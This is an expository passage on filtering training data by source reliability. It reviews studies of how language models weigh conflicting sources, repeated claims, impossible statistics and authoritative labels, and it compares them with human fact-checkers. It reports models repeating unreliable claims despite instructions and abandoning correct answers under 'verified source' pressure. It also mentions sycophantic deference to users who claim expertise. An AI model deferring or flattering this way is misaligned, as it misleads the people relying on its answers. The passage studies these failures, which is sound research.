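One objection to filtering by reputation is that it removes accurate but little-known sources. Visokay and colleagues' figures on machine-written text support this. In August 2026, the most central group of domains held only 2.7% of pages, so a developer who kept only that group would discard about 97%, including the nearly three-quarters of pages on the least central sites that contain no AI text.

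Ratings also reflect the judgement of the people who make them. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) notes that the popular ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check follow one editorial framework and may miss differences between topics. One of the lists behind *CRED-1* includes categories for satire and bias, which aren't the same as fabrication. When the two lists disagree about a site, *CRED-1* takes the lower rating, so an unfairly low rating in one list can determine the result.

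The objection is strongest against filters that admit only well-known sites. A developer can instead block sites with a documented record of forgery and treat unrated sites as unknown rather than unreliable. It can keep doubtful pages with a source label or a lower weight, which preserves claims that a blocklist would delete. This approach gives up some protection, because new clones and propaganda sites also start out unrated. But removing every minor source would be worse for subjects that major outlets ignore. If only a local history club and a propaganda network have written about a village, and the filter removes only the club's site, the model will learn the propaganda version with nothing to contradict it.

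## How well do trained models judge sources they are shown?

Most filters score each page separately, using its address, format or wording. A capable language model can also compare several pages on the same subject, note where they conflict, and decide which account has better support. A developer could use its notes to remove documents, give them less weight, or write a reconciled account for the next model to train on. This would add the comparison between documents that ordinary pretraining lacks.

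A model that judges a document well in its prompt won't necessarily discount the same document in training. For example, credible names influence models in prompts but made little difference in Slocum and colleagues' training documents.

### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

In August 2025 Ahdritz and Kleiman published the SMeL (Synthetic Media Literacy) Test. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of seven sources. Three were reliable (the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times* and Wikipedia), one was doubtful (Reddit), and three were unreliable (the message board 4chan, a fan-fiction site, and rambling conspiratorial texts with no author). Each document had a source label, and the models being tested couldn't answer from memory because the subjects were invented.

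In the first task, only an unreliable document answered the question, so the right response was "I don't know". In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document gave slightly different figures. In the third, the models had to write a factual summary based on one document of each kind, and another model checked whether the summary included the unreliable document's facts. Every prompt included an instruction to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table gives the error rates for the three unreliable sources, and each range covers the different pairings.

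| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only an unreliable source has an answer | 99–100% | 96–100% | 99–100% | 37–71% |
| Two sources contradict each other | 10–28% | 1–7% | 1–28% | 3–16% |
| Summary of two sources | 20–46% | 24–42% | 41–56% | 5–25% |

The reasoning model o3 usually chose the reliable figure when two documents disagreed, but it almost always repeated an unreliable figure that nothing contradicted. This is a serious weakness in a model that annotates training data, because a false claim on an obscure subject may go uncontradicted. Recognising a bad source didn't always help. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, yet its summary named a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

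Ahdritz and Kleiman also paired real Reuters articles with articles from unreliable sites and inserted a contradictory detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8%, up from an average of 20.3% on the invented documents, and Gemini's was 24.0%, up from 9.3%. Gemini answered "I don't know" in 22% of cases, so it rarely gave the wrong detail.

Newer models differ widely. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on scenarios in which two sources disagree and differ only in their track records. Trusted checks had confirmed seven of one source's eight earlier reports and four of the other's. The researchers swapped the two records and measured how far each model's choices moved towards the source that now had the better record. In a separate request, they also asked each model which source had the better record.

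| Model | Named the source with the better record | Shift when the records were swapped | Shift when reports came from separate observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 point |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0 points |

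Zhang and colleagues don't treat either choice as correct, but the log-odds rule for weighing sources favours switching. If the records reflect the sources' true reliabilities, the first source favours its answer by 7 to 1, and the second provides no evidence because it is right half the time. A model that picks the more probable answer should therefore switch every time, as GPT-6 Sol did.

The last column comes from a test of independence, in which several reports trace back to either separate observations or a single one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded strongly to this difference, while GPT-6 Sol hardly responded. But GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by 42 points in a simpler test with two speakers, so a model's sensitivity to independence depends on how the evidence is arranged.

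When the prompt included a trusted record that settled the question, every model except the two smallest was right at least 96% of the time. The models differ mainly in how they weigh evidence that remains in dispute.

### Repetition without new evidence

*Whose Facts Win?* (January 2026) gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables about an invented person, building or event. It measured how much the probability of each answer changed when the tables had named sources. Overall, the models preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

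Repetition could reverse this order. When the prompt showed one social media account's table twice and a government agency's table once, all 13 models favoured the social media claim. Two copies from different accounts had about the same effect. But when the researchers listed both accounts above a single copy, the models still preferred the government's claim. The models responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources.

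A repeated claim shouldn't count as new evidence. Suppose the agency is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and each social media account is right 60% of the time. When one account contradicts the agency, the odds favour the agency by 6 to 1, however often the account repeats itself. It would take six such accounts, each checking independently, to outweigh the agency.

The models in this experiment had to choose an answer without reasoning first, which may have increased the effect of repetition. Repetition mattered much less in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, which explain where each report came from more clearly than web pages usually do. Repeating a report shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 points, having a second speaker pass it on shifted them by 6, and replacing the shared observation with separate ones shifted them by 59.

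A misleading majority of sources can also make a model change a correct answer to a wrong one when it reviews its own work. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had models answer TruthfulQA questions using ten search results, check which results supported or contradicted the answer, and then answer again. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy rose from 82.60% to 85.03%, although a prompt that only encouraged attention to the evidence reached 83.87%. In one failure, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because four of the documents stated that chewing is illegal too.

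When Liu and colleagues also had gpt-oss-20b rate the documents' trustworthiness before answering again, accuracy rose from 85.03% to 85.19%. That is about one more correct answer in 600 questions, too few to show that the ratings helped. Source labels have had mixed effects. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) describes an experiment in which labels distinguishing retrieved passages from text the model had generated raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another.

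### Impossible numbers in a convincing style

Historians also check whether a document's contents are plausible in themselves. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested models on this with workplace message threads in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One analyst disagreed with the others and cited a study of 2,400 customers with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. A sample that size should give an interval about 3.5 points wide.

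When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed only the analyst's claim, it spotted the impossible interval every time. In the threads, its estimate moved 67% of the way from the other sources' average to the analyst's figure when the statistics were impossible, and 68% when they were valid. When reasoning about the customer threads, it questioned the impossible interval 15% of the time, and it still relied on the analyst in about two-thirds of those cases.

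Much of the analyst's influence seems to have come from the description of the study method, since the analyst had little without it. Style can also make a false claim more persuasive. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, found that a formal tone and appeals to authority were among the most persuasive ways to state such a claim to 18 open models.

Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist that named the exact statistical checks. They conclude that it produced only blanket scepticism, because trust in valid statistics often fell too. But in their figures, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones better with the checklist than before. Opus 4.5 moved 28% of the way towards the analyst when the statistics were impossible and 50% when they were valid, and GPT-5.4 moved 26% and 54%. However, writing such a checklist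 requires knowing which flaws to look for.

### What fact-checkers do differently

Much of the research on how people learn these skills comes from the psychologist Sam Wineburg and colleagues. In a 1991 study, Wineburg had historians and high-school students think aloud while they read documents about the Battle of Lexington. The historians usually checked who had written a document before reading it, which Wineburg called sourcing, and compared its claims with those in the other documents, which is called corroboration. The students did both much less and tended to trust a textbook excerpt most.

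Those habits were not enough on the web. In 2019 Wineburg and Sarah McGrew reported how 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluated live websites. The historians and students mostly stayed on the page, where official-looking logos and domain names often fooled them. The fact-checkers glanced at the page, then left it to look up its owner on other sites, a method Wineburg and McGrew called lateral reading. They reached better conclusions in much less time. In a later study by Wineburg's group, high-school students improved at this skill after six lessons.

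The SMeL Test doesn't allow a fair comparison with these people, because its models couldn't look beyond the documents they were given. A model with web search could read laterally, and *ReadProbe* (2023) demonstrated a tool that uses a language model with search to help people do so. Lateral reading would expose a cloned news site once the real newsroom had published a warning. It would help less when most search results on a subject come from the same propaganda network. A developer could check each domain once and reuse the result for all its pages, but the web has tens of millions of domains.

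### Teaching models to use reliability

In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on about 15,000 examples in which each document had a high, medium or low credibility rating. In training, the ratings reflected how relevant a document was to the question. The example answers explained how the ratings and the documents' contents led to the correct answer.

One of their tests used multiple-choice questions about the news, with three fake articles for every genuine one. All the fakes had a low rating. Mistral-7B answered 20.4% of the questions correctly without ratings, 31.5% with ratings in the prompt, and 61.3% after the special training. Learning to use ratings of relevance therefore also helped the models use ratings of reliability.

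The gain is smaller when compared with a proper control. A Llama 2 model trained on the same questions without ratings or explanations scored 38.3% when ratings were added to the test prompt, and the version trained with both scored 44.2%. So most of the second model's improvement over its original 21.3% came from ordinary practice at answering questions. More importantly, Pan and colleagues supplied the ratings. Their training teaches a model to use someone else's judgement of a source, so a developer with unrated pages would still have to rate them.

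Training can also reduce a specific weakness. *Whose Facts Win?* fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not one of the tables was repeated. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a table with no source competed with one from a government agency, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. The training had used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the result extended to new kinds of source.

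Instructions can also have a large effect. When Zhang and colleagues restated the facts about each source at the end of the prompt and added a general rule for weighing evidence, the shift after swapping the track records rose from 1 point to 64 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 65 for Qwen3.6-27B. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B still did not use the records.

Recent work on fact-checking uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by strengthening the responses that earn higher rewards. *Veri-R1* (2025) rewards a model for finding the evidence in a reference set and for checking claims correctly. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026), which checks text and images together, rewards correct verdicts and correct source attributions. It also rewards overlap with the reference evidence, but only when the attribution is correct. Both methods need people or programs to identify the good evidence in advance. *EvidenceRL*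 (2026) rewards answers that stick to the supplied evidence, which discourages invention but could also reward repeating falsehoods in that evidence.

To reward a model for judging sources well, developers would show it documents of mixed reliability and score its answers against verified ones. The majority view among the documents would have to be right in some examples and wrong in others, or the model could earn the reward just by counting documents.

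### When the reputable source is wrong

A test of judgement would also need some examples in which prestigious sources are wrong. In the SMeL Test's contradictions, the answer from the encyclopedia or newspaper is always correct, and in Pan and colleagues' news test, the fake articles always have the lowest rating. A model that followed the most prestigious source without reading anything else could get full marks on the first and do very well on the second. These tests therefore can't distinguish good judgement from deference.

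In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and added a note that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. The note changed 45 to 88% of the correct answers in seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4. Gemini-3.1-Pro was the exception. In the open models, the most authoritative wording had the largest effect. The same wrong answer had less effect on most models when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert, so training a model not to flatter users may not fix this problem.

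Changing an answer is sometimes right, though. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and a source that is right 95% of the time contradicts it. The odds are 9 to 1 for the model's answer and 19 to 1 for the source's, so the model should switch. If it is 99% sure, it should keep its answer. A model that merely defers would switch about equally often in both situations, so a test should compare questions where the model was nearly certain with questions where it was guessing. The note also used a generic label, and models might respond differently to a named newspaper with a known record.

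Other evidence suggests that authority has too much influence on some models. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) found that wrong endorsements did more harm as the endorser's stated expertise rose, and made 11 models more confident in their wrong answers. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found that a wrong hint weakened the internal signs of the correct answer to a medical question in three small models. The signs weakened more when the hint came from a higher authority, and step-by-step reasoning only partly restored them.

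Kumar and Chopra reduced the effect by removing a pattern of internal activity linked to endorsements, which cut Qwen3.5-27B's agreement with wrong sources on trivia questions from 42.7% to 5.2%. But they didn't test whether the model still accepted corrections from sources that were right, and a model that ignored every source would have done just as well on this test.

A model that defers to established sources when it annotates training data would mark a newspaper's mistake as reliable and a local history club's correction as doubtful. A model that distrusts every source would give both a low rating, even though the correction is the only accurate account.
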